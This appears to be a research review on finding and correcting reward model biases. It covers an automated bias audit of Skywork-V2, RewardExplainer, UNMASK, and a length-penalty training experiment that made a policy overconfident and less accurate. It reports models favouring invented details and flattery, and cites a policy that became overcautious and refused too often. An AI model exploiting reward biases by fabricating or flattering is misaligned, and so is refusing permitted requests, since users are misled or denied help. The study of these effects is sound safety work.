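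*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that spurious correlations in ordinary validation data can also lead to a poor choice of model. In preference data, for example, if longer answers win more often in the validation pairs, the setting with the highest accuracy may leave some of the length bias in place. BiasReducer partly avoids this by accepting a loss of up to 2 points, but it is unclear how much loss to accept when the bias is unknown.

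The objection is a good reason for developers to use whatever target data they have, but it does not support a claim about unforeseen biases, because a developer with 200 flattering answers to tune on has already foreseen flattery. Nested selection is a compromise that uses known bias families in place of the unknown one, though Zaveri's result suggests this may not work well.

Researchers could therefore run the final test twice, first with settings chosen on the other bias families and then with settings chosen on separate examples from the withheld family, and clearly label the second result. If the method fails both times, choosing better among the same candidate settings would probably not have helped. If it succeeds only the second time, it can reduce the bias, but only for a developer who already has examples of it.

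## Searching for biases nobody listed: an automated audit of Skywork-V2

BiasReducer corrects a fixed list of attributes and was tested on benchmarks that measure a fixed list of biases. Wang and colleagues, who devised the measure of bias strength described earlier, instead automated a search for biases in a trained reward model without naming them in advance. They applied it to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2), which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Fein and colleagues also tested this model, but they chose the biases themselves and relied mainly on questions with known answers. Searching without a list covers more kinds of answer, but it needs a judge to decide which features are undesirable.

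### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests for the assistant's political opinions, and used a language model to turn each into a set of user prompts. They searched each topic separately because a reward model may favour a feature only on certain prompts. For example, Skywork-V2 strongly preferred lists on how-to questions but not on a broad mix of prompts.

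They sampled answers from six open models and scored them with Skywork-V2. Another language model then read several scored answers to the same prompt and proposed features that might explain the scores. The researchers reversed the scores so that this model looked for features of apparently bad answers. They also didn't mention reward model biases to it, because it might have repeated the ones in its training data.

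The researchers tested each proposed feature by having GPT-5-mini add it to existing answers with minimal edits. They looked for features that greatly raised the reward model's score but had a low win rate, meaning that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seldom preferred the version with the feature.

These two goals can conflict. Suppose feature A adds 2 points and has a win rate of 40%, B adds 1 point and has a win rate of 10%, and C adds 0.8 points and has a win rate of 30%. B beats C on both measures, but neither A nor B beats the other on both. The search therefore favours features like A and B, which lie on the Pareto frontier. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the process repeats. Five rounds cover 320 candidates per topic. Two searches that tried the same number of candidates in fewer rounds did worse, but the researchers ran each version only once.

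The researchers tested at most ten candidates per topic on a validation set of new prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as additional rewriters. Testing many candidates produces some false positives, so they multiplied each p-value by the number of candidates and required a result below 0.05. They then removed near-duplicates and features that people would not find undesirable. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

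The final test used unseen prompts and a stricter rule that required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. The researchers doubled the middle of the three p-values, multiplied it by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01, so the middle p-value itself had to be below about 0.0003.

### Ten confirmed biases

Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table averages the results over the three rewriters. The last column shows how often each feature already appeared in the sampled answers.

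| Topic | Feature | Added score | Judge win rate (%) | Already present (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Uncited quotation from an official | 1.21 | 13 | 1.6 |
| The model's consciousness | Technical clarifications in brackets | 1.72 | 34 | 5.5 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.79 | 12 | 10.2 |
| Political opinions | Opening claim to be objective | 1.27 | 39 | 0.4 |
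| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.16 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.56 | 22 | 33.1 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.82 | 21 | 6.0 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | 1.21 | 33 | 16.5 |
| Unethical behaviour | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 1.47 | 20 | 0.0 |
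| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.19 | 34 | 5.5 |

Of the other seven, two failed on the reward model's preference, three on the judge's, and two on both. Some of these may still be real preferences, because the final test was stricter than validation. For instance, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference either way.

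The ten confirmed biases may belong to far fewer than ten families. Wang and colleagues published three randomly chosen pairs for each of the quotation, mental health suggestion and common mistakes biases. In eight of these nine pairs, the original answer declines to help or to verify something, often in a single short sentence. The rewriters were told to keep the length about the same, but one extra sentence can more than double the length of such an answer. The search may partly have found a general preference for anything longer than a bare refusal.

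### From a typing error to triple spaces

The search reached the triple-space bias by starting from a typing error in one sampled answer. It first proposed spelling and typographical errors, then repeated words, then extra spacing and finally triple spaces. On the search prompts, these features changed the score by −0.40, −0.76, +0.91 and +0.41 points, and the judge's win rates were 6%, 0%, 22% and 3%. The first two features survived even though they lowered the score, presumably because their win rates were so low. A search that kept only features that already raised the reward model's score would have dropped this sequence in the first round.

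Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces added 2.37 points on conspiracy theories but subtracted 3.68 points on workplace emails. The average effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. Averaged over all 20, it was only 0.07 points, so an audit on a broad mix of prompts could easily have missed the bias.

### Invented details

The finding about quotations led the researchers to a broader bias. In one pair, a user asks whether a patch to the game Elden Ring secretly let PlayStation and PC players play together. The original answer says it can't verify this, and the rewritten one adds an invented denial from the game's developer.

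Wang and colleagues suspected that Skywork-V2 favoured invented details in general. Before seeing the test results, they wrote a feature by hand for specific, subtly false information about a fictitious event. This feature raised the score by 2.52 points on average, about twice as much as the quotation did, and the judge's win rate was 15.6%. The search had found only a special case of this bias, so a developer who corrected the reward model for invented quotations alone might leave much of the bias in place.

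### What the search can miss

To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues injected three known biases, toward section headers, lists, and opening with a word such as "Sure". For each one, they added a bonus to the reward model's score for every answer with that feature, and subtracted the same amount from a second copy of the score that stood in for the judge. They added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the first step of the search proposed the feature.

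It could do so even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. However, success depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled answers, and the search seldom proposed features that were rare or nearly universal. If a fraction f of answers has the feature and the language model reads k answers to a prompt, the chance that it sees answers both with and without the feature is

$$1-f^k-(1-f)^k$$

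With eight answers, this is 99% when half of all answers have the feature but only 8% when one in 100 does.

Each condition had only ten trials. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, and five out of ten with anything from 24% to 76%. The injected features are also simple and familiar, so the search may be worse at finding subtle biases.

However, the test covered only the first step, and later rounds can find features that don't appear in the sampled answers. Five of the 17 finalists, including triple spaces, appeared in 0.0% of those answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases in Skywork-V2, but a test on three easy features is weak evidence for that.

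### Using the search to test debiasing

Wang and colleagues did not test a debiasing method, but their search could provide a fresh test of one:

1. Fix the method and all its settings before the search begins.
2. Search the original and the debiased reward model separately, using each model's own scores. Give both searches the same prompts, number of candidates, rounds, rewriters and judge.
3. Combine the two lists of features, then measure every feature on both models. Use new prompts and at least one rewriter that neither search used.
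4. Divide each bias strength by the standard deviation of that model's scores. Otherwise, a method that merely halved every score would appear to halve every bias.
5. Sort the features into families, and report separately those outside the families the method targeted.
6. Run a new search after any change to the method, because the biases already found may have influenced the change.

The number of biases in each list is weak evidence on its own. If one search finds ten and the other finds six, the difference could easily be chance, so each search needs several repeats. Planting the same few biases in both models would help check that the search is equally sensitive in both. If it finds four of five planted biases in the original but only one in the debiased model, a shorter list for the debiased model is little evidence that it has fewer biases.

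### Why searching only the original model is misleading

Searching only the original model and counting how many of its biases remain after debiasing would take less work, but it would make almost any method look better than it is. As with the best of 20 settings, the largest measured effects are partly luck and tend to shrink when measured again, even without debiasing.

Testing on new prompts doesn't rule out that some features were selected by luck with a particular rewriter, because Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini to rewrite answers during the search. On the unseen test prompts, the 17 finalists raised the score by an average of 2.03 points with GPT-5-mini, 1.31 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.80 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5-mini may express features more strongly, but choosing the finalists based on its rewrites would produce the same pattern. The largest gap was for long, multi-sentence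 bullet points in TikTok ideas, which added 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini and less than 1 point with either of the others.

Perfect measurement would not solve the problem either. Suppose a debiasing method only reshuffles a reward model's biases. Across all possible features, the bias strengths average zero and have the same spread before and after, with a correlation of ρ. If the relationship is linear, features with strength t in the original model will have an average strength in the debiased model of

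$$\mathbb{E}[\,d \mid o=t\,]=\rho\,t$$

where o and d are a feature's strengths in the original and debiased models. With ρ at 0.7, biases of 2 points in the original average 1.4 points after debiasing. The method appears to have removed 30% of the bias when it has removed none overall. An equal search of the debiased model would find other features with a strength of 2 points there and an average of 1.4 in the original. Combining two lists of equal length gives 1.7 points for both models, which correctly shows no improvement.

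The second search also looks for biases that debiasing created. For example, if a method trains a reward model to penalise confident wording, the model may start to favour needless hedging. A search of the original model would be unlikely to find this bias, because it arose only after debiasing.

### RewardExplainer: finding biases in order to remove them

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, looks for a reward model's biases in order to repair them. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, then checks each explanation in two ways. Adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one's. The paper then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both checks. Even after this training, only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed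 both, depending on the reward model and the explainer.

To find biases, the researchers kept explanations that passed both checks on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. This avoids the need for an AI judge at that step, but a disagreement on one pair doesn't establish that the feature caused the mistake. GPT-5.5 then filtered and grouped the explanations. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced the six suspected biases mentioned earlier:

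- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's context
- broadening the scope of the answer
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The search was partly guided toward known biases, even though it had no predefined list. The explainer's instructions mention length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts. About a fifth of its training examples came from two datasets chosen to cover known kinds of reward hacking, including one from Bharadwaj and colleagues, so it is not surprising that several of the six biases resemble familiar ones.

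The researchers added the suspected biases to rejected answers and fine-tuned three reward models on the modified data, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the same total amount of ordinary data alone. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Reward model | Benchmark | Original (%) | Ordinary data (%) | Targeted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
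| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-V2-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of the gain on RewardHackBench for every model. The targeted data mattered more on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but added almost nothing for the Skywork model.

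RewardHackBench's results by category give some idea of whether the repair carried over to other weaknesses. None of RM-Mistral-7B's six suspected biases is a preference for off-topic answers, yet its accuracy in that category rose from 47.4% to 74.3%. Ordinary data accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy to 69.5%. The remaining 4.9 points may be transfer, although training against unnecessary broadening could also help a model reject off-topic answers.

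*RewardExplainer* reports no new search of the repaired models, so it is unknown whether they acquired other biases. Such a search would need a new explainer, because the existing one learned from the original model's scores and might keep proposing that model's biases.

REFORM also looks for a reward model's failures in order to repair them, and adds them to the model's training data. Wang and colleagues' search can find biases for either repair or testing, but a developer can't use the same bias for both. Once a developer trains against invented quotations, further examples of them test only a bias the method has already seen.

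### UNMASK: finding cues in the preference data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data instead of the model. A language model reads unlabelled examples and writes each suspected cue as a short piece of code, such as a test for whether a text has more than five digits. Running the code on every example shows exactly which ones contain the cue. The researchers look for cues that predict the label in one part of the data, then check that the same cues predict it in another.

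A model does not always learn to rely on a cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava showed this with two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, which they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They removed each of ten cues from examples while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the cue with the strongest link to a label, which had an odds ratio of 10.

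They also applied the discovery step to RewardBench 2. It found several cues that researchers already associate with reward model bias, including length and formatting. In mathematics, the odds of containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were 22.7 times as high for preferred answers as for rejected ones. In the safety questions, refusal phrases in reply to requests for personal information appeared only in preferred answers, but refusing may well be the right response there. The names of Harry Potter's school houses also predicted preferred answers in one category, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise specific to that topic.

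*UNMASK* did not test a reward model on these cues, so this part of the paper only lists candidate biases for repair or testing. Researchers would still need counterfactual pairs to see which ones a reward model uses. The code could be useful sooner in a leave-one-bias-out test, where it could check the training data for traces of the withheld bias. This would not work for every bias, because a short piece of code can detect headings or stock phrases but not flattery in general.

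### The judge's own biases

If the reward model and the judge both overrate formatting, for example, the search will treat formatting as a real improvement. A debiasing method could also appear to succeed by giving the reward model more of the judge's biases, because the search would then find fewer disagreements.

The judge may also reject features that some people would welcome. Suggesting professional support to a distressed user is not obviously a fault, although it could seem dismissive to someone who asked about a conspiracy theory. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice of judge matters little as long as it is capable and broadly shares human values. They published example pairs so that readers could check the judgments, but did not report a systematic comparison with human votes. Such a comparison would be cheap for ten finalists, since 100 votes on each feature would give a 20%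 win rate a margin of error of about 8 points.

Researchers could also audit the judge. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar automated search for biases in judges, which adds each confirmed bias to a library and uses the library to look for more. Reading the judge's explanations is not enough. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found that features such as writing formality affected decisions even though the models did not cite them as reasons.

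### Features a policy may never produce

Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may not learn some of these biases, because the features are so far from what it would normally write. Under the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, a bonus of w points multiplies the odds of a feature by e^(w/β), if the answers are otherwise equally good. Triple spaces add about 1.2 points, so the factor is about 163,000 when β is 0.1. If one answer in a billion had triple spaces before training, about one in 6,000 would have them under the optimal policy. But a real training run might never produce an answer with triple spaces, and then the policy could not learn that they are rewarded.

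Praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance adds only 0.56 points, but it already appeared in 33% of the sampled answers. With the same β, the optimal policy would do it 99% of the time. A weak bias towards a common feature can matter much more than a strong bias towards a rare one, so a test of debiasing should report both how common each feature is and how strongly the reward model favours it. Wang and colleagues still consider biases towards rare features worth finding, because it is hard to predict which features will emerge during training.

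## A length penalty that produced overconfidence

The automated search found features that Skywork-V2 overrates but did not show what a policy trained on it would learn. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy on Skywork-V2 with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

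### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 600 steps, using the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\text{Skywork}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each. With a penalty of 8, shortening an answer from 204 tokens to 170 gains 2.7 points, about as much as Skywork-V2 adds for the strongest of the ten biases that the search confirmed.

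The table gives averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
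| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Here the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice test. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of correct answers that the policy changed to wrong ones after the user questioned them.

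Most of the added overconfidence came from lower accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 points with a penalty of 8, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points. The wide interval suggests the four runs differed a lot, so the size of that loss is uncertain. If the errors are roughly symmetric and independent, the true loss could be from 3 to 27 points.

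The policy's stated confidence also became less informative. AUROC, the chance that the policy states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Scaling down all the stated probabilities would not fix this, because their order would stay the same.

The calibration figures for a penalty of 8 seem inconsistent. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy in separate bands of confidence, and with the usual formula it cannot be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Here the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43, a difference too large for rounding alone. This could have happened if replies without a readable confidence counted as wrong answers but were left out of the calibration error. Lamparth and colleagues consider a rise in refusals unlikely but did not measure it, so some of the lost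 accuracy might come from replies that failed to answer the question.

### Why the zero-penalty runs matter

The length penalty must have caused the damage, because runs with the penalty set to zero made answers slightly longer but left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged. Those runs used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps. Comparing the policy before and after training could not have isolated the penalty's effect, because RLHF may itself make answers more assertive, and Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that it does.

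They do not show how the length penalty produced overconfidence. The researchers argue that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add length, and that reward models already tend to prefer confident answers. At a penalty of 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, on top of whatever Skywork-V2 deducts for sounding unsure. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They suggest checking whether Skywork-V2 gives higher scores to the more confident of the policy's answers to the same prompt when length is held constant.

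Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and a penalty of 4 brought the length back to about where it started. The side effects at that level were small and not statistically clear, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. The clear harm appeared with a penalty of 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that excessive correction causes harm elsewhere than that correction of any size does.

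Sycophancy did not change reliably, but the test could have missed a moderate change, because the margin of error on the difference between no penalty and a penalty of 8 is about 8 points either way. There was some reason to expect a rise, since a length penalty might favour answers that endorse the person's behaviour. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, endorsing answers were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. The training experiment tested whether the policy gives up a right answer under pressure, so it doesn't show whether the penalty favours endorsement.

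### Drift and change in true reward

An audit distribution such as JudgeBiasBench is fixed, but the policy-induced distribution (the answers an optimised policy writes) changes whenever the reward model does. A correction can therefore look perfect in the audit and still do harm after optimisation, because the policy may write answers unlike any in the audit.

To detect this, Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing two policies with the same starting point: π, optimised against the original reward model, and π′, optimised against the corrected one. For each feature φⱼ that the correction did not target, the off-target drift is

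$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

and the change in true reward is

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$$

where R measures what the developer really wants from an answer. In the experiment, π is the policy trained without a penalty and π′ is the one trained with a penalty of 8. The drift in stated confidence is +0.04. If TriviaQA accuracy stands for true reward, the change is −0.15.

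Together, the two quantities define the possible outcomes:

| Change in true reward | No drift in other spurious features | Drift in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | Success | Contaminated success |
| None | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Decrease | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Contaminated success is the easiest problem to overlook, because the answers really do improve overall while another bias changes unnoticed.

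Lamparth and colleagues class their result as harmful substitution, which assumes that confidence is spurious. Under their definition, a feature is spurious only if it doesn't help predict true reward once the prompt and the other features are known. Stated confidence predicts which answers are right, at least across different questions. If it also predicts this among answers to the same question, it isn't spurious under this definition, and the result would count as overcorrection, though the policy would be just as inaccurate.

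### Four starting policies with the same audit results

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution alone can always tell success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. They construct four cases, one for each outcome, that differ only in the starting policy and give identical audit results.

A simplified version has two spurious features, length and confidence, and one feature that matters, accuracy. The reward model adds up all three, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction removes length from the sum. If the features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, the correction changes the average of feature j in the optimised policy by

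$$\Delta_j = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\,\phi_j)$$

The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the starting policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate or less. With β at 1, the four cases are:

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Drift in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
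| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy A tends to ramble when it is wrong, so rewarding length encouraged wrong answers, and removing that reward helps. Policy D writes longer answers when it has more correct information to give, so the same correction makes its answers less accurate. In policies B and C, shorter answers tend to sound more confident, so removing the reward for length also makes these policies sound more confident.

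The audit cannot distinguish these four cases because its answers, and their scores both before and after the correction, are the same whichever starting policy the developer trains. Knowing the true reward of every audit answer doesn't help, since those rewards are also the same in all four cases. Adding more biases to the audit doesn't help either. A leave-one-bias-out test on fixed pairs can show that a reward model has become less biased in a way its designers did not target, but not that a policy trained on it will improve.

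In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls in the two cases with drift. Lamparth and colleagues still count this fall as drift because their definition includes changes in either direction. A fall may well be welcome when the reward model overrates the feature, so reports should state whether each feature rose or fell.

The theorem shows that audits can fail, but not how often they do, so they can still be useful. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy on a fixed test set with the quality of the policies optimised against them. More accurate reward models generally gave better policies, though some with similar accuracy gave policies of quite different quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

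The theorem also need not apply if an audit's answers come from the starting policy. Researchers can then weight each answer by e^(r/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy, and estimate the outcome of optimisation without any training. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy would favour answers that are rare in the sample. If scores are normally distributed and optimisation would raise the average by two standard deviations, the weights make 10,000 answers about as informative as 180. If it would raise the average by three, the same 10,000 answers are only slightly more informative than a single answer.

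The choice of audit answers can even change the correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues gave a reward model a curved preference for a spurious feature, so its score rose with the feature among typical answers but fell among answers with very little of it. If the feature were length, a correction fitted to typical answers would remove a bonus for length, while one fitted to unusually short answers would remove an apparent penalty for length. With the same reward model and starting policy, true reward fell by 0.10 under the first correction and rose by 0.14 under the second.

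### When measuring the policies is enough

By contrast, a second theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature for both π and π′. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined in terms of these averages, but the theorem provides a precise list of what to measure.

It also makes demanding assumptions. Researchers must be able to measure true reward and know which features are spurious. No feature may duplicate the others, and it must be possible to change each one while keeping the rest fixed. Real text often violates this last condition. For example, a five-word answer can't contain 20 bullet points. Rewards and features must also be bounded on the starting policy's answers.

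The theorem describes policies that have reached the optimum for a given β, but real training usually stops earlier. The length experiment probably stopped far from the optimum. There, with β at 0.02 and a penalty of 8, each token saved would multiply an answer's odds by e⁴, about 55, if Skywork-V2 scored the answers equally. GRPO normally rescales rewards, which weakens this effect, but an average reduction of 34 tokens is still small by comparison. The outcome table also works for partly trained policies because it uses only their averages, but the result may change with further training, as it did in some of the planted-bonus experiments.

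### A downstream check

These results suggest a practical test to run after the audit:

1. Choose two starting policies of different origin, preferably from different developers.
2. Optimise each one against the original and the corrected reward model, with the same prompts, seeds and amount of training. Use best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run.
3. Put the two reward models' scores on the same scale.
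4. Measure a panel of features in the resulting answers, including some that the method's designers never saw.
5. Measure correctness in more than one way, using a judge that had no part in the reward.
6. Report the results for each starting policy separately, with the direction and margin of error of every change.

Two starting policies are too few to represent all the others, but testing both can reveal that a correction works for one and fails for the other. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a separate reason to test more than one in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy very slowly if it gives similar scores to the answers that policy is likely to write. A reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may barely separate another's.

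This also means a short run can show little drift because the policy has barely learned anything. Razin and colleagues derive a minimum training time that grows as the variance of the scores shrinks. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum. A correction that flattens the scores may therefore delay drift without preventing it. Reports should include how far each policy moved from its starting point and how much its reward rose, so that readers can tell a harmless correction from a run that stopped too early.

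Best-of-N takes less compute than training, but it cannot show how training would change the policy's ability to answer new questions. It also always picks the highest-scoring answer, while the training objective only makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Sampling from the N answers with probability proportional to e^(r/β) follows that objective more closely, and approaches an exact match as N grows.

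The reward models need the common scale because a correction can change how strongly scores influence the policy, even if it leaves most rankings alone. Removing a bias usually narrows the spread of scores, but can widen it if the bias partly cancelled out other features. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the variance rises from 1.25 to 2, which has about the same effect on training as lowering β by a fifth. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of answers removes this difference in scale.

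Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Refusals should be tracked too. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of length penalty in which the policy became overcautious and refused too often, although that experiment did not compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised policy. Optimisation pressure does not always shift to the same feature, so measures chosen to catch one known failure could easily miss the next.

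Evaluations need several measures of correctness for a similar reason. If the researchers had used only MMLU, they would have seen shorter answers with no loss of accuracy. The damage appeared when the policy had to produce an answer itself.

If true reward falls, repeating the test with weaker corrections can help explain why. If a partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the targeted feature probably carried useful information or was correlated with something that did. The length experiment is a rough version of this test because it tried a penalty of 4 as well as 8. TriviaQA accuracy was 0.52 with the smaller penalty and 0.56 with none, so there is no sign that a milder correction would have improved factual accuracy.

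### How much drift counts as none

Experiments almost always measure some drift, so researchers need a threshold for what counts. Lamparth and colleagues use the margin of error by default, treating any change within it as no drift. Oddly, this makes success easier to claim with less data. A 6-point rise in sycophancy would count as no drift in a study with an 8-point margin, even though it would count as drift in a larger study with a small enough margin.

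A better rule is to set a limit on acceptable drift beforehand and claim success only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. For a behaviour that occurs in about half of answers, a margin of error of 3 percentage points on the difference requires roughly 2,100 answers from each policy, before allowing for variation between training runs. Fitting the whole interval within a 3-point limit would require more, because the measured difference will rarely be exactly zero.

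Large panels, by contrast, are prone to false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to drift when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution. Measuring any suspicious feature again in fresh runs would separate false alarms from real substitutions.

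Averages can also hide real changes. Suppose a policy states 80% confidence in every answer, and after the correction it states 60% in half its answers and 100% in the rest. The average drift is zero, but the policy now sounds certain half the time. Sycophancy could likewise rise on political questions and fall on medical ones. Reports should therefore include the spread of each feature and separate results for the main kinds of prompt. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect it to matter less for length, confidence and sycophancy, where the known biases mostly affect the average.

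True reward is even harder to measure, because researchers can only approximate it. TriviaQA accuracy is a reasonable measure of factual reliability, but the training prompts covered many other tasks, and some users would value the shorter answers. A developer who combined accuracy and brevity into one measure might reach a different conclusion.

### Held-out features in the panel

Even with good measurements, a clean result means only that the researchers found no substitution within the panel. Designers who know the panel can also tune their method to it. For instance, they could add a confidence penalty to the length penalty and pass a test on both features, while the policy shifts to elaborate formatting or needless refusals. This would be selection leakage again, so outsiders should choose some of the features.

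Confidence was partly a held-out feature in the length experiment, because the penalty depends only on length and nobody tuned it to control confidence. But the researchers had good reason to expect confidence to change, so the result doesn't show how often a length penalty would affect a feature chosen without that expectation.

Held-out features are useful in both the audit and the downstream check, because the two can disagree. A length penalty deducts the same amount from two answers of equal length, so it doesn't change Skywork-V2's preference between a confident and a hesitant version. A leave-one-bias-out test on pairs matched for length would therefore give a transfer ratio of zero for confidence, suggesting that the penalty has no effect on it. The trained policy nevertheless became more confident. Testing pairs in which the hesitant answer was longer would have given some warning,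 since the penalty increases the preference for the confident answer in those pairs.

The automated search for unlisted biases could supply candidates for the panel, but researchers would need to measure them again in the policies' own answers. A more direct approach would be to give a language model answers from π and π′, without identifying which policy is which, and have it propose differences between them. Researchers could then measure each difference on new answers. This might catch a feature that nobody had listed, including one that the original reward model never favoured.

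Testing a few held-out features provides only limited assurance. If ten independently chosen features show no meaningful drift, as many as 26% of similar features could still be drifting, at 95% confidence. With 30 features, the figure falls to about 10%. These calculations assume that the features are independent draws, so testing ten features that all measure how confident a response sounds would provide little more assurance than testing one.

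## Published length corrections re-tested under best-of-N

The length penalty subtracted the same amount from an answer's score for each extra token. Two published methods instead estimate a particular reward model's length bias and remove only that. Lamparth and colleagues tested both by having corrected reward models choose among 64 answers to each prompt. One correction had almost eliminated the correlation between score and length by its designers' measure, but it made some reward models choose worse answers.

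### Subtracting what length predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of an answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from a batch of scored answers and subtract it, which requires no retraining and no preference labels:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r\big(n(y)\big)$$

Here n(y) is the number of characters in the answer, and r̂(n) is the score that a local regression predicts for an answer of that length. For a 400-character answer, the regression takes the answers closest to 400 characters, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and fits a straight line through their scores. The line's value at 400 is the predicted score. Repeating this at every length produces a curve. The procedure then refits the curve several times, giving less weight to answers whose scores are far from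 it.

Suppose a 1,600-character answer scores 3.0 and a 400-character one scores 2.6, and the curve predicts 2.5 and 1.7 at those lengths. Subtracting the predictions gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

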